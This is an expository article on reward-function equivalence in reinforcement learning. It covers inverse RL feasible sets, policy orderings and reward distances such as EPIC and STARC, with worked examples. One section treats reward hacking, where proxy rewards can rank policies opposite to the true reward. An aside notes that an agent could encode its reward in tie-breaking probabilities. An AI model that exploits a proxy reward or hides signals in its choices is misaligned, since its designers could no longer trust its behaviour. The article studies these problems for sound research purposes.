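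Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning use the same formula to describe the "feasible set", which contains every reward that makes an expert's policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) splits each feasible reward into a shaping term and an advantage term, which can differ from zero only for actions the expert never takes. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the values and gaps can differ at each step. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), some later work treats the formula as a "reward mapping", which takes a value function and an advantage function and has the feasible set as its range. These feasible sets also allow gaps of zero for actions the expert doesn't take, so they are slightly larger than the equivalence classes here.

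### What an observer can learn from an optimal agent

An observer who sees an optimal policy can identify the reward's equivalence class if the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. The class depends on which actions the agent takes, not how often it takes them. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point about the feasible set. A finite sample may miss very rare actions, so the paper assumes a known minimum probability for every action the expert uses, and states that the problem can't be learned without one.

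Suppose instead that two actions are tied and the agent always takes the same one. An observer who assumes that the agent would have used every optimal action will conclude that the other action is worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild error for someone who only wants an optimal policy, since the inferred reward still doesn't make any bad action optimal. (They also have to rule out an agent that uses ties to send messages. Such an agent could in principle encode its entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it chooses one tied action over another.)

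An optimal agent's policy doesn't reveal the sizes of the gaps, because the agent never takes a worse action, whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. A softmax agent's policy reveals all of them to an observer who knows β. With β = 1, for example, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities of waiting and taking is 0.44, which is the gap. A softmax agent's policy therefore determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

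Often the observer sees only the states that the agent visits. In the variant where taking gives 2, the agent takes at once and never reaches B, so its behaviour doesn't show which actions are optimal there. The rewards in B are still constrained, though. If collecting gave 5, waiting would be worth 0.72 × 5 = 3.6, more than the 2 from taking, and the agent would have waited. To keep the 5, the observer has to lower the reward for waiting, for example to −2, which makes waiting worth only 1.6. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version, in which any actions may be optimal in the unvisited states but the visited states must keep their original optimal actions.

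### A cone of rewards for each pattern of optimal actions

Suppose that R₂ and R₃ have the same optimal actions, with values ψ₂ and ψ₃. Adding their two equations shows that R₂ + R₃ has the values ψ₂ + ψ₃ and that its gaps are the sums of the old gaps. The old gaps are both zero for optimal actions and both positive for all others, so R₂ + R₃ has the same optimal actions. So does any positive multiple of R₂. Each equivalence class is therefore closed under addition and positive scaling, which makes it a convex cone in the space of rewards. If two observers infer different rewards from the same class, they can average them and still get the same optimal policies.

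The cone in the example comes from two inequalities. Let t, w, c and b be the average rewards for taking, waiting, collecting and going back to A (the action "return"). If waiting and collecting are optimal, B has the value c and A has the value w + 0.72c. They are the only optimal actions exactly when

w + 0.72c > t

c > b + 0.9 × (w + 0.72c)

Both inequalities are linear in the rewards, so each boundary of the cone is flat. If we keep w and b at 0, as in the original reward, we can plot t on the horizontal axis and c on the vertical axis. The plane divides into four wedges that meet at the origin.

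| Optimal actions | Where they are the only optimal actions |
|---|---|
| wait, collect | c is above 0 and above 1.39t |
| take, collect | t is positive and c is between 0.9t and 1.39t |
| take, return | t is positive and c is below 0.9t |
| wait, return | t and c are both negative |

The original reward, with t = 1 and c = 2, is in the first wedge. Doubling it moves the point directly away from the origin, so it stays in the same wedge. Lowering c from 2 to 1.1 while keeping t = 1 moves the point into the second wedge, even though collecting still gives more than taking and both give more than 0. Preserving the order of the individual rewards is therefore not enough to preserve the optimal policies, as Skalse and colleagues also point out.

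On the line between two wedges, two actions are tied. For example, taking and waiting are both optimal when t = 1 and c = 1/0.72, or about 1.39. At the origin, all rewards are zero, so every policy is optimal.

Four of the nine equivalence classes in the full five-dimensional space have a single optimal action in each state, and their cones have five dimensions. Each tie sets one gap to zero, which removes one dimension. The four classes with one tie therefore have four dimensions, and the last class, with ties in both A and B, has three. The zero reward belongs to this last class and lies on the boundary of the other eight, because multiplying a reward by any positive number, however small, leaves its optimal actions unchanged.

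If a reward has no ties, small enough errors in it don't change the optimal policy, whereas an arbitrarily small error can break a tie. At the original reward, the first inequality holds with 0.44 to spare. If none of the four average rewards changes by more than 0.16, its two sides can move towards each other by at most 0.16 × 2.72, or about 0.435. The second inequality has even more room, so no such change can alter the optimal policy.

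### Ng and Russell's inequalities

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had already described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Its rewards have the form R(s), so the immediate reward in a state is the same for every action, and actions differ only in the expected value of the next state. Oh's lecture slides on the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start the derivation from this observation.

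Let π be a deterministic policy. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and P_a for the matrix when it takes action a in every state. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

P_π V^π ≥ P_a V^π

in every state. The values of π satisfy V^π = R + γP_π V^π, which we can solve to get V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives a condition on the reward alone:

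(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

When the dynamics, the discount factor and the policy are fixed, the matrix multiplying R is known, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in R, one for each state and action.

To apply it to the example, let x be the reward for being in A and y the reward for being in B, with 0 in the end state. If the agent waits in A and collects in B, B is worth y and A is worth x + 0.72y. Waiting is optimal in A if its expected next value, 0.8y, is at least the 0 from taking, so y must be at least 0. Collecting is optimal in B if its next value, 0, is at least the x + 0.72y from returning, so x must be at most −0.72y. The reward from the previous section that wrongly explained the agent's behaviour, with −1 in A and 1 in B, satisfies both inequalities. So does any reward that is negative in A and 0 in B, although taking is then also optimal because the first inequality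 becomes an equality.

The inequalities allow equality, so the cone they describe includes its boundary, and the zero reward satisfies them for every policy. *Learning from humans*, an introduction in The Gradient, explains that Ng and Russell therefore treated the task as an optimisation problem. Among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, their methods look for one with other desirable properties, such as separating good policies clearly from bad ones. If the inequalities are strict for every action the expert doesn't take, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for problems with a fixed number of steps.

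Ng and Russell's sets overlap, so they do not divide rewards into equivalence classes. The zero reward shares an optimal policy with every other reward. If sharing one optimal policy made two rewards equivalent, all rewards would be equivalent to the zero reward and therefore to each other. Requiring equivalent rewards to have exactly the same set of optimal policies avoids this problem.

### Additions that are safe for every reward

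An optimality-preserving transformation of one reward R₁ may change the optimal policies of another reward. To turn the original reward into the one in the recipe, we add 8 to the reward for taking, 10 for waiting, −2 for collecting and −10 for returning. Suppose taking had originally given 1.8 instead of 1. The agent should then take, since waiting is worth only 1.44. After the same four additions, taking is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 10, so the agent should wait.

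*Calculus on MDPs* identifies which terms can safely be added to any reward. As in the discussion of the necessity theorem, a term F is safe for every reward exactly when every policy is optimal under F alone. The paper proves that this is equivalent to all actions in each reachable state having the same optimal Q-value under F alone.

The paper states this for a family of environments with the same possible transitions, but each step of the proof works in a single environment. If every policy is optimal under F, then any two actions in a reachable state s must be equally good, because one optimal policy reaches s with positive probability and always takes the first action there, and another does the same with the second. Conversely, if the actions in each reachable state are equally good, no policy can do better than another.

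We can now work out what F looks like. If all the actions in each state have the same Q-value under F, that Q-value is the value of the state, V_F(s). The gaps are all zero, and the recipe's equation becomes

E[F(s, a, s′)] = V_F(s) − γE[V_F(s′)]

Setting Φ = −V_F turns the right-hand side into γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), the average of a potential-shaping term. F has the same average as this term for every state and action, so it differs from it only by redistribution over successor states. Conversely, shaping and redistribution are both safe for every reward. In one known environment, the additions that are safe for every reward are therefore exactly the combinations of the two. (In states that the agent can never reach, F can be anything if we judge policies only by their return from the start. The stricter definition of an optimal policy requires equal Q-values there too.)

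The additions of 8, 10, −2 and −10 fail this test because they widen the taking gap from 0.44 to 1 and the returning gap from 0.704 to 1. If we keep ψ(A) = 10 and ψ(B) = 0 but leave both gaps unchanged, the additions become 8.56, 10, −2 and −9.704. These are the averages of a shaping term with Φ(A) = −8.56 and Φ(B) = 2, so they are safe for any original reward. The safe additions are also the rewards in the three-dimensional class where all actions are tied.

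Even with the dynamics fixed, any other addition can make every optimal policy suboptimal for some choice of original reward. Suppose that F does not make all policies equally good, and let the original reward be −F/2. Adding F changes the reward to F/2. A policy that was optimal before the addition has the lowest possible return under F, and one that is optimal afterwards has the highest, so no policy is optimal under both rewards. For example, let F be a bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B. This bonus was harmless with the example's original rewards, but if the only reward is −0.25 for making that move, the agent should take. Adding the bonus changes the −0.25 to 0.25, and the agent should now wait and keep returning to A.

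Which changes are safe therefore depends on whether they have to work for one reward or all rewards, and in one environment or all environments. The bottom row of the table covers terms that the designer adds regardless of the original reward. Positive scaling doesn't appear there because the amount it adds depends on the original reward.

| | In one known environment | Under every transition function |
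|---|---|---|
| Changing one given reward | Any change that keeps the gaps of the optimal actions at zero and those of all other actions positive | Positive scaling, potential shaping and some other changes, such as the swap of 1 and 0.5 in Skalse and Abate's example |
| Adding the same term to every reward | Potential shaping combined with redistribution over successor states | Potential shaping only |

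## How much more is needed for two rewards to rank all policies alike?

Optimality-preserving transformations can change the gap of each non-optimal action separately, so they can reorder the policies below the best. For example, lowering the reward for taking from 1 to −10 leaves waiting and collecting optimal, but the policy that takes immediately now ranks below the policy that goes round the loop, whose return is still 0.

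This table lists increasingly strong conditions on what two rewards have in common in a fixed environment. Each condition implies all those above it.

| What the two rewards share | How they can differ | A change to the example that meets this condition but no stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one optimal policy | In any way that leaves a common optimal action in each state | Setting every reward to 0 |
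| All optimal policies | Any values, and any positive gaps for the non-optimal actions | Lowering "take" to −10 |
| The policy ordering | Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling | Doubling every reward |
| All advantages | Shaping and redistribution | Shaping with Φ(A) = 1 |
| All Q-values | Redistribution | Adding 1 when waiting leads to B and subtracting 4 when it ends the episode |

The first condition is not an equivalence relation, as the previous section explained, but the other four are. Skalse and Abate point out that equivalence relations on rewards do not generally form a single sequence like this one.

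Earlier sections covered every row except the policy ordering. We know that shaping, redistribution and positive scaling preserve this ordering, but we don't yet know whether any other changes do.

### Occupancy measures

The proof describes each policy by how often it makes each transition. The occupancy measure of a policy π gives, for each transition, the discounted expected number of times that the policy makes it:

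η^π(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ × P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

To get the policy's expected return, we multiply each of these numbers by the reward for that transition and add up the results:

J(π) = Σ η^π(s, a, s′) × R(s, a, s′), summed over all transitions

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. The expected return is linear in the occupancy measure.

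Here are the numbers for the example, with the two outcomes of waiting combined:

| Policy | take | wait | collect | return | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait in A, collect in B | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Wait in A, return from B | 0 | 2.84 | 0 | 2.05 | 0 |

The 0.72 is the probability of reaching B, 0.8, discounted by one step. In the last row, the agent gets back to A with probability 0.8 after two steps, so each round counts 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648 times as much as the one before. The total number of waits is therefore 1/(1 − 0.648), or about 2.84.

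If an agent flips a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs. Our policies depend only on the current state, so they can't remember a coin flip. But there is always a policy of this kind with the same occupancy measure, which chooses each action in proportion to its averaged number. Suppose the agent flips a coin between taking in A and going round the loop. The averages are 0.5 for taking and 1.42 for waiting, so the equivalent policy waits in A with probability 1.42/1.92, or about 0.74, and always returns from B. (Waiting with probability 0.5 would have a different effect, because the agent chooses again each time it gets back to A.)

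### The theorem on policy orderings

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues left the policy ordering to future work. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then settled the question. For a fixed transition function and discount factor:

Two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over successor states and positive scaling.

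It remains to prove that no other change preserves the ordering. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ have the same policy ordering. Let π⁺ be a best policy under R₁ and π⁻ a worst one, and assume for now that their returns differ. Any policy π has a return between these two, so for some λ between 0 and 1,

J₁(π) = λJ₁(π⁺) + (1 − λ)J₁(π⁻)

The right-hand side is the return from choosing π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise. Some policy has the occupancy measure of this mixture, and it ties with π under R₁. Since R₂ gives the same ordering, the two must also tie under R₂, and therefore

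J₂(π) = λJ₂(π⁺) + (1 − λ)J₂(π⁻)

As λ rises, both returns rise in a straight line. One is therefore a linear function of the other, with the same positive a and the same b for every policy:

J₂(π) = a × J₁(π) + b

Because expected return is linear in the reward, every policy has a return of b under the reward F = R₂ − aR₁. All policies therefore tie under F, and the previous section showed that any such reward is a combination of shaping and redistribution. So R₂ is aR₁ plus a combination of shaping and redistribution, which completes the proof.

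The argument resembles the earlier one comparing trajectories with lotteries. Some of those lotteries could not arise in any environment, but an agent can always follow a mixture of two policies.

If all policies tie under R₁, then π⁺ and π⁻ have the same return and λ is undefined. But then all policies tie under R₂ as well. Both rewards are combinations of shaping and redistribution, so their difference is too, and the theorem still holds.

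Skalse and Abate also assume that the agent can reach every state from the start, since rewards in unreachable states don't affect the ordering. They suggest removing those states from the model.

Since the three transformations don't depend on where the agent starts, two rewards that rank policies alike from one initial distribution also do so from any other, though the ranking itself may change with the distribution. An agent that starts in A and chooses to take gets a return of 1, whatever it would do in B. If it starts in B, collecting gives 2, while returning to A and then taking gives 0.9.

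### How a ranking determines the sizes of the gaps

Shaping and redistribution don't change any action's gap, and scaling multiplies all gaps by a common factor. Two rewards therefore rank all policies alike exactly when their gaps are proportional. In the example, the gaps are 0.44 for taking and 0.704 for returning, so every reward with the same ranking has gaps in the ratio 0.625 to 1.

A ranking contains no numbers, but it can determine this ratio because it includes ties involving randomised policies. For example, suppose the agent always waits in A, and in B it returns with probability 5/9 and collects otherwise. Its expected return is exactly 1, the same as for taking at once. If the reward for taking were 0.9 instead of 1, the three deterministic policies in the table would keep their order, but this tie would disappear.

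We can also count how much information about the reward the ordering contains. A reward assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, which makes |S| × |A| × |S| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Redistribution can change |S||A|(|S| − 1) of these freely, because only the average for each state and action is fixed. Shaping can change another |S|, one for each potential. What remains is

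|S|(|A| − 1)

With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward has 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Redistribution accounts for 360 of them and shaping for 10. The remaining 30 determine the advantages, and the policy ordering determines these 30 up to a common positive factor.

A policy also has |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, which Skalse and Abate use to finish their proof. Among policies that take every action with positive probability, different policies have different occupancy measures, and small changes in the policy cause small changes in the measure. By a theorem of topology, the occupancy measures therefore form a region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The more dimensions this region has, the fewer changes of reward leave every policy's return the same. With this many dimensions, shaping and redistribution account for all of those changes.

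In the example, leaving aside the end state, there are 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 dimensions, so we can draw every policy as a point in a plane. Let x be the discounted number of times the agent collects and y the number of times it returns. These determine how often it takes and waits. The possible points form a triangle, whose corners are the three policies in the table. Under the original reward,

J = 1 + 0.61x − 0.49y

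and when "take" gives −10,

J = −10 + 15.89x + 4.89y

Under either reward, policies with equal returns lie on parallel lines across the triangle. The ordering depends only on the slope of these lines and the direction in which the return rises. Infinitely many directions are possible, so the rewards in the example fall into infinitely many classes when grouped by policy ordering, but only nine when grouped by optimal policies.

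### What optimal behaviour reveals about the ordering

Optimal policies don't determine the sizes of the positive gaps. If two or more actions are non-optimal, their gaps could be in any ratio, and each ratio gives a different policy ordering. The optimal policies therefore determine the ordering only if at most one action in the whole environment is non-optimal.

Across all states, up to |S|(|A| − 1) actions can be non-optimal. This number is 1 only when there is one state and two actions. Skalse and Abate prove that in every other environment, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank policies differently.

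Even then, the optimal policies may determine the ordering for particular rewards. If taking and waiting are tied in the example, and collecting is better than returning, only one gap is positive, so the optimal policies determine the ordering. They also determine it in the other three classes with one tie and in the class where all policies are optimal. But these five classes all involve an exact tie, and a reward chosen at random would almost certainly belong to one of the other four. Skalse and Abate call exceptions like these five marginal.

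By contrast, an observer who knows β can infer all of a softmax agent's gaps, and an observer who is wrong about β still gets the ordering right. For example, if β is 1 but the observer believes it is 2, the inferred gaps are 0.22 and 0.352, half their true sizes but in the correct ratio. Skalse and Abate prove that being wrong about β is the only kind of mistake about a softmax agent that always leaves the inferred ordering correct. The corresponding result holds for an agent with an entropy bonus when the observer is wrong about the bonus's weight.

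### Rewards that never rank two policies in opposite ways

A weaker requirement than identical rankings is that the two rewards never contradict each other. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards "hackable" if some policy is strictly better than another under the first reward and strictly worse under the second, and "unhackable" otherwise. If two rewards are unhackable, policies that tie under one may still be strictly ranked under the other. If a designer trains an agent on an unhackable proxy for the true reward, improving the proxy return cannot lower the true return.

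Unhackability isn't an equivalence relation either, because a constant reward is unhackable with every other reward.

The paper's introductory example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can choose any set of rooms to clean, the proxy never reverses the true ranking, because leaving out the kitchen loses at most 1 of the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic can reverse the ranking, because it places cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth 2.

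Even the better proxy ranks some policies wrongly once randomised policies are allowed. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 1 for the owner and 0 under the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on average under both. The first robot is therefore better for the owner but worse under the proxy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies, either they rank all policies alike or at least one of them ranks all policies equally. Allowing ties to differ therefore adds only the case where one reward ties every policy.

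The triangle shows why. Each reward has a line of equal return through any given policy in the triangle's interior. If the two lines cross, they divide the triangle into four parts, and in one of these every policy has a higher return than the given one under the first reward and a lower return under the second. If the lines coincide but the returns rise in opposite directions, the rewards disagree about every pair of policies that don't tie. The only remaining case is that the lines coincide and the returns rise in the same direction, which gives the same ordering.

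This argument needs only a small patch of the triangle around one policy, so the theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies and to policies within any fixed margin of optimal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general proof, which compares the directions in which a small policy change raises each return. This proof also covers a single reward under two different transition functions.

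The result changes if we compare only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic ones. We can alter one reward gradually and stop when two policies first tie, before any pair has reversed order. In the example, lowering the reward for taking from 1 to 0 changes the returns of the three deterministic policies from 1.44, 1 and 0 to 1.44, 0 and 0. The two rewards are unhackable on these policies, but their orderings differ because the last two policies now tie.

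Skalse, Howe and colleagues stated that such a reward exists for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same occupancy measure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Expected return rises, falls or stays constant along a line, so a reward can only produce one ordering of the policies, its reverse, or a tie between all of them.

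Two policies always lie on a line, but there is only one comparison to get right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the 2022 definition, which it describes as particularly strict, to just two policies, one that is optimal for an estimated reward and one reference policy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues agree that their definition may be too strict. It counts policies that do badly under the proxy and well under the true reward, even if training would never find them. For example, they say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. They still conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to one that represents broad human values. They recommend validating a policy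 trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

### Rankings of single trajectories

People who provide data for reward learning usually compare individual trajectories, not policies. In a deterministic environment, two rewards that rank all trajectories alike have the same optimal policies, because the agent can choose its trajectory and the best policy follows the best one.

This can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose that the unlucky outcome of waiting, in which the episode ends at once, gives −0.1 under one reward and −10 under another, and that all other rewards are as in the original example. Both rewards rank all trajectories from A the same way. Any trajectory that ends with taking or collecting has the same positive return under both, and going round the loop forever gives 0. A trajectory that ends with the unlucky outcome has a negative return, which is closer to 0 the more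 times the agent has gone round the loop first. But waiting and then collecting has an expected return of 1.44 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.42 under the first reward and 1.44 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.56 under the second. The agent should therefore wait under the first and take under the second.

The ranking shows that the unlucky outcome is the worst of the three the agent can get without returning to A, but not how much worse it is. The agent needs to know this to weigh a one-in-five risk. Policy orderings contain this information because a policy's expected return averages over the outcomes.

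The reverse implication also fails. Redistribution leaves all Q-values unchanged, but in an earlier example it moved the unlucky outcome of waiting from worst to best among three trajectories. Having the same trajectory ranking therefore neither implies nor follows from the stricter conditions in the table, so it can't be ordered among them.

People who make mistakes can provide more information than people who don't. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who chooses between two trajectories with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their returns. Such a person would choose taking over the unlucky outcome about 75% of the time if the unlucky outcome has a return of −0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time if it has a return of −10. Repeated comparisons would therefore reveal the difference between the returns, given unlimited data and exact knowledge of how the mistakes arise.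 Asking people to compare lotteries over trajectories would also reveal the relative sizes of differences in return, without relying on mistakes.

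## How can two rewards be tested for equivalence or measured for difference?

Two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, but this can be hard to tell by inspection. If they also differ in other ways, we may want to know how serious the difference is.

The obvious measure is numerical distance. Treat each reward as a list of numbers, square the differences, add them up and take the square root (the L2 distance). In the example, the original reward gives 1 for taking, 2 for collecting and 0 for everything else. Its L2 distance from 100 times itself is 99 × √5, or about 221, although the two rank all policies identically. If we shrink the reward to a thousandth of its size and compare it with its own negative, the distance is only about 0.0045, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues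 (2023), in *STARC*, raise both problems and propose a family of distances that avoids them. (The name stands for "standardised reward comparison".)

### Canonicalise, normalise, compare

A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward with a standard representative, chosen so that shaping and redistribution make no difference to it.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its own size, so that scaling makes no difference either. If it is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
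3. Compare. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise uses the values V of a fixed policy, calculated separately under each reward:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

The expectation is over next states, so the result is the same for every s′ and equals the advantage of action a under the fixed policy. Two rewards have the same advantages exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution, as the first step requires. The policy need not be good under either reward, but it must be the same for both.

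Suppose the fixed policy is to wait in A and collect in B. This policy is optimal under the original reward, so the canonical form consists of the optimal advantages: −0.44 for taking, −0.704 for returning and 0 for the other two actions. With the reward shaped by the deliberately bad potential, V(A) = 0.44 and V(B) = 7. The advantage of taking is again 0 − 0.44 = −0.44, and that of returning is again 5.9 − 7 + 0.9 × 0.44 = −0.704.

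| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward (average) | Canonical form of both | Canonical form of the doubled original | All three, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.88 | −0.530 |
| wait | 0 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| collect | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| return | 0 | 5.9 | −0.704 | −1.408 | −0.848 |

The last column shows each canonical form divided by its L2 norm, which is 0.83 for the first two rewards and 1.66 for the doubled one. The three results are identical, so the rewards are equivalent in this environment.

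Lowering the reward for taking from 1 to −1 gives a reward that isn't equivalent to the original. Its canonical form is −2.44 for taking and −0.704 for returning, or −0.961 and −0.277 after normalising. Skalse and Abate halve the L2 distance between the two normalised rewards to keep it between 0 and 1, which gives 0.36 here. The original reward and its negative are at distance 1.

### What a distance should guarantee

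Suppose somebody uses R₂ in place of the true reward R₁, and R₂ leads them to switch from policy π₁ to policy π₂. The loss under R₁, known as regret, is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R₁, so the formula limits the loss as a share of what was at stake. A distance is complete if it also gives a lower limit. For some positive constant L and any two rewards, there must be at least one such switch that loses L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂) or more. (Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between two rewards under which all policies tie.)

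If d is sound, a small distance guarantees a small loss, and if d is complete, a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that it is zero exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way.

They also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. To see why, let W be the largest possible loss as a share of the range. If d is sound and complete, W lies between L × d and U × d. If d′ is too, with constants L′ and U′, then W is at most U′ × d′. Hence L × d ≤ U′ × d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′, and the same argument works the other way round. (If all policies tie under R₁, the share is undefined, but we can swap the two rewards.)

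The constants can matter in practice. If the fixed policy in the example takes in A instead of waiting, the distance between the original reward and the one with −1 for taking falls from 0.36 to 0.16, but W stays at 82%. The worst switch starts from a policy that flips a weighted coin to choose between taking, with probability 0.59, and waiting and collecting. That policy returns 1.18 under the original reward and 0 under the altered one. Going round the loop also returns 0 under the altered reward, so that reward permits a switch to the loop, which loses 1.18 out of a range of 1.44. A STARC distance of 0.16 can therefore accompany a loss of 82%, and because U and L depend on the environment, the same distance can correspond to different losses in different environments.

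These two rewards also have the same optimal policy, so an agent that optimises one also optimises the other. Almost every environment has pairs like this, so someone who is sure the agent will reach an optimum may find STARC too strict. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest looking for weaker ones.

### EPIC, which ignores the dynamics

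Gleave and colleagues had introduced the first distance of this kind in 2020, under the name equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC). They wanted a distance that would remain meaningful if the agent were later deployed in a different environment, so EPIC doesn't use the transition function. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action, all drawn from distributions the user chooses. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The second term loses γΦ(s′) and the third gains Φ(s), so these changes cancel. The remaining changes involve only the average potential, and they cancel because S and S′ have the same distribution.

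EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a "coverage distribution" of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect positive correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Because correlation ignores scale, this calculation performs both steps 2 and 3.

| | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Changes it ignores | Potential shaping and positive scaling | Potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over successor states |
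| Use of the true dynamics | None | Needs the transition function, or samples from it |
| Regret bound | Upper bound only, relative to the size of the numbers in the reward, under any dynamics | Upper and lower bounds, relative to the range of possible returns, in one environment |

The EPIC bound says that using the optimal policy for R₂ instead of the one for R₁ loses at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ)

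where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ is the L2 size of R₁. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make. With uniform coverage of 10 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 400, so the bound may be uninformative unless D is tiny.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Soundness fails in the example if we add 1,000 to the original reward for waiting and reaching B, subtract 4,000 for waiting and ending the episode, and make the same two changes to the negative of the original reward. The changes average to zero, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders, and their STARC distance is 1. But their EPIC distance is close to 0, because the shared changes dominate both canonical forms. The EPIC bound still holds only because ‖R₁‖ is now very large.

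This isn't a mistake if the dynamics are unknown. If waiting led to B with a probability other than 0.8, the thousands would no longer average out, and both rewards could favour the same action in A. EPIC's lack of a lower bound is also partly unavoidable. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. However, EPIC assigns a nonzero distance to some pairs of rewards that agree everywhere, such as Skalse and Abate's pair with 1 and 0.5 swapped.

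In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed an intermediate option, the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), which draws the next states in EPIC's formula from the true transition function. One of its terms can still involve impossible transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues describe a cycle of three states in which every possible transition has reward 0. In this example, two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance, although all policies are equally good under both.

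### Do the distances predict anything?

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on hand-written rewards for an agent that accelerates left or right along a line. EPIC measured a distance of less than 0.001 between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it. Two simpler measures failed to recognise the rewards as equivalent. The one based on the correlation between episode returns gave 0.56, and a numerical search for the closest equivalent reward gave 0.58. The search also took 31 hours to produce all its comparisons, while EPIC took less than two.

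In the main experiment, an agent in a maze had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Four algorithms learned rewards from synthetic data. Gleave and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the true one, then trained new agents on it with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a "mirage" reward by hand, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The returns below are calculated with the true reward.

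| Reward | EPIC distance, random policy | EPIC distance, expert policy | EPIC distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
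| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, distance predicts return well, even in the altered maze, but it can fail for the mirage. Random agents rarely reach the spot and experts never go near it, so this disastrous reward looks almost perfect on either set of transitions. Only transitions from the mixture, which gets around the wall and then wanders, reveal the flaw.

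Skalse, Motwani and colleagues ran a larger but more artificial test. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards, and measured how strongly each of 223 distances correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the formula above. Replacing L2 with sums of absolute values raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The test favours STARC, since the dynamics were known and regret was measured under those same dynamics. The results also depend heavily on the second and third steps. EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 when combined with measures based on the largest single entry.

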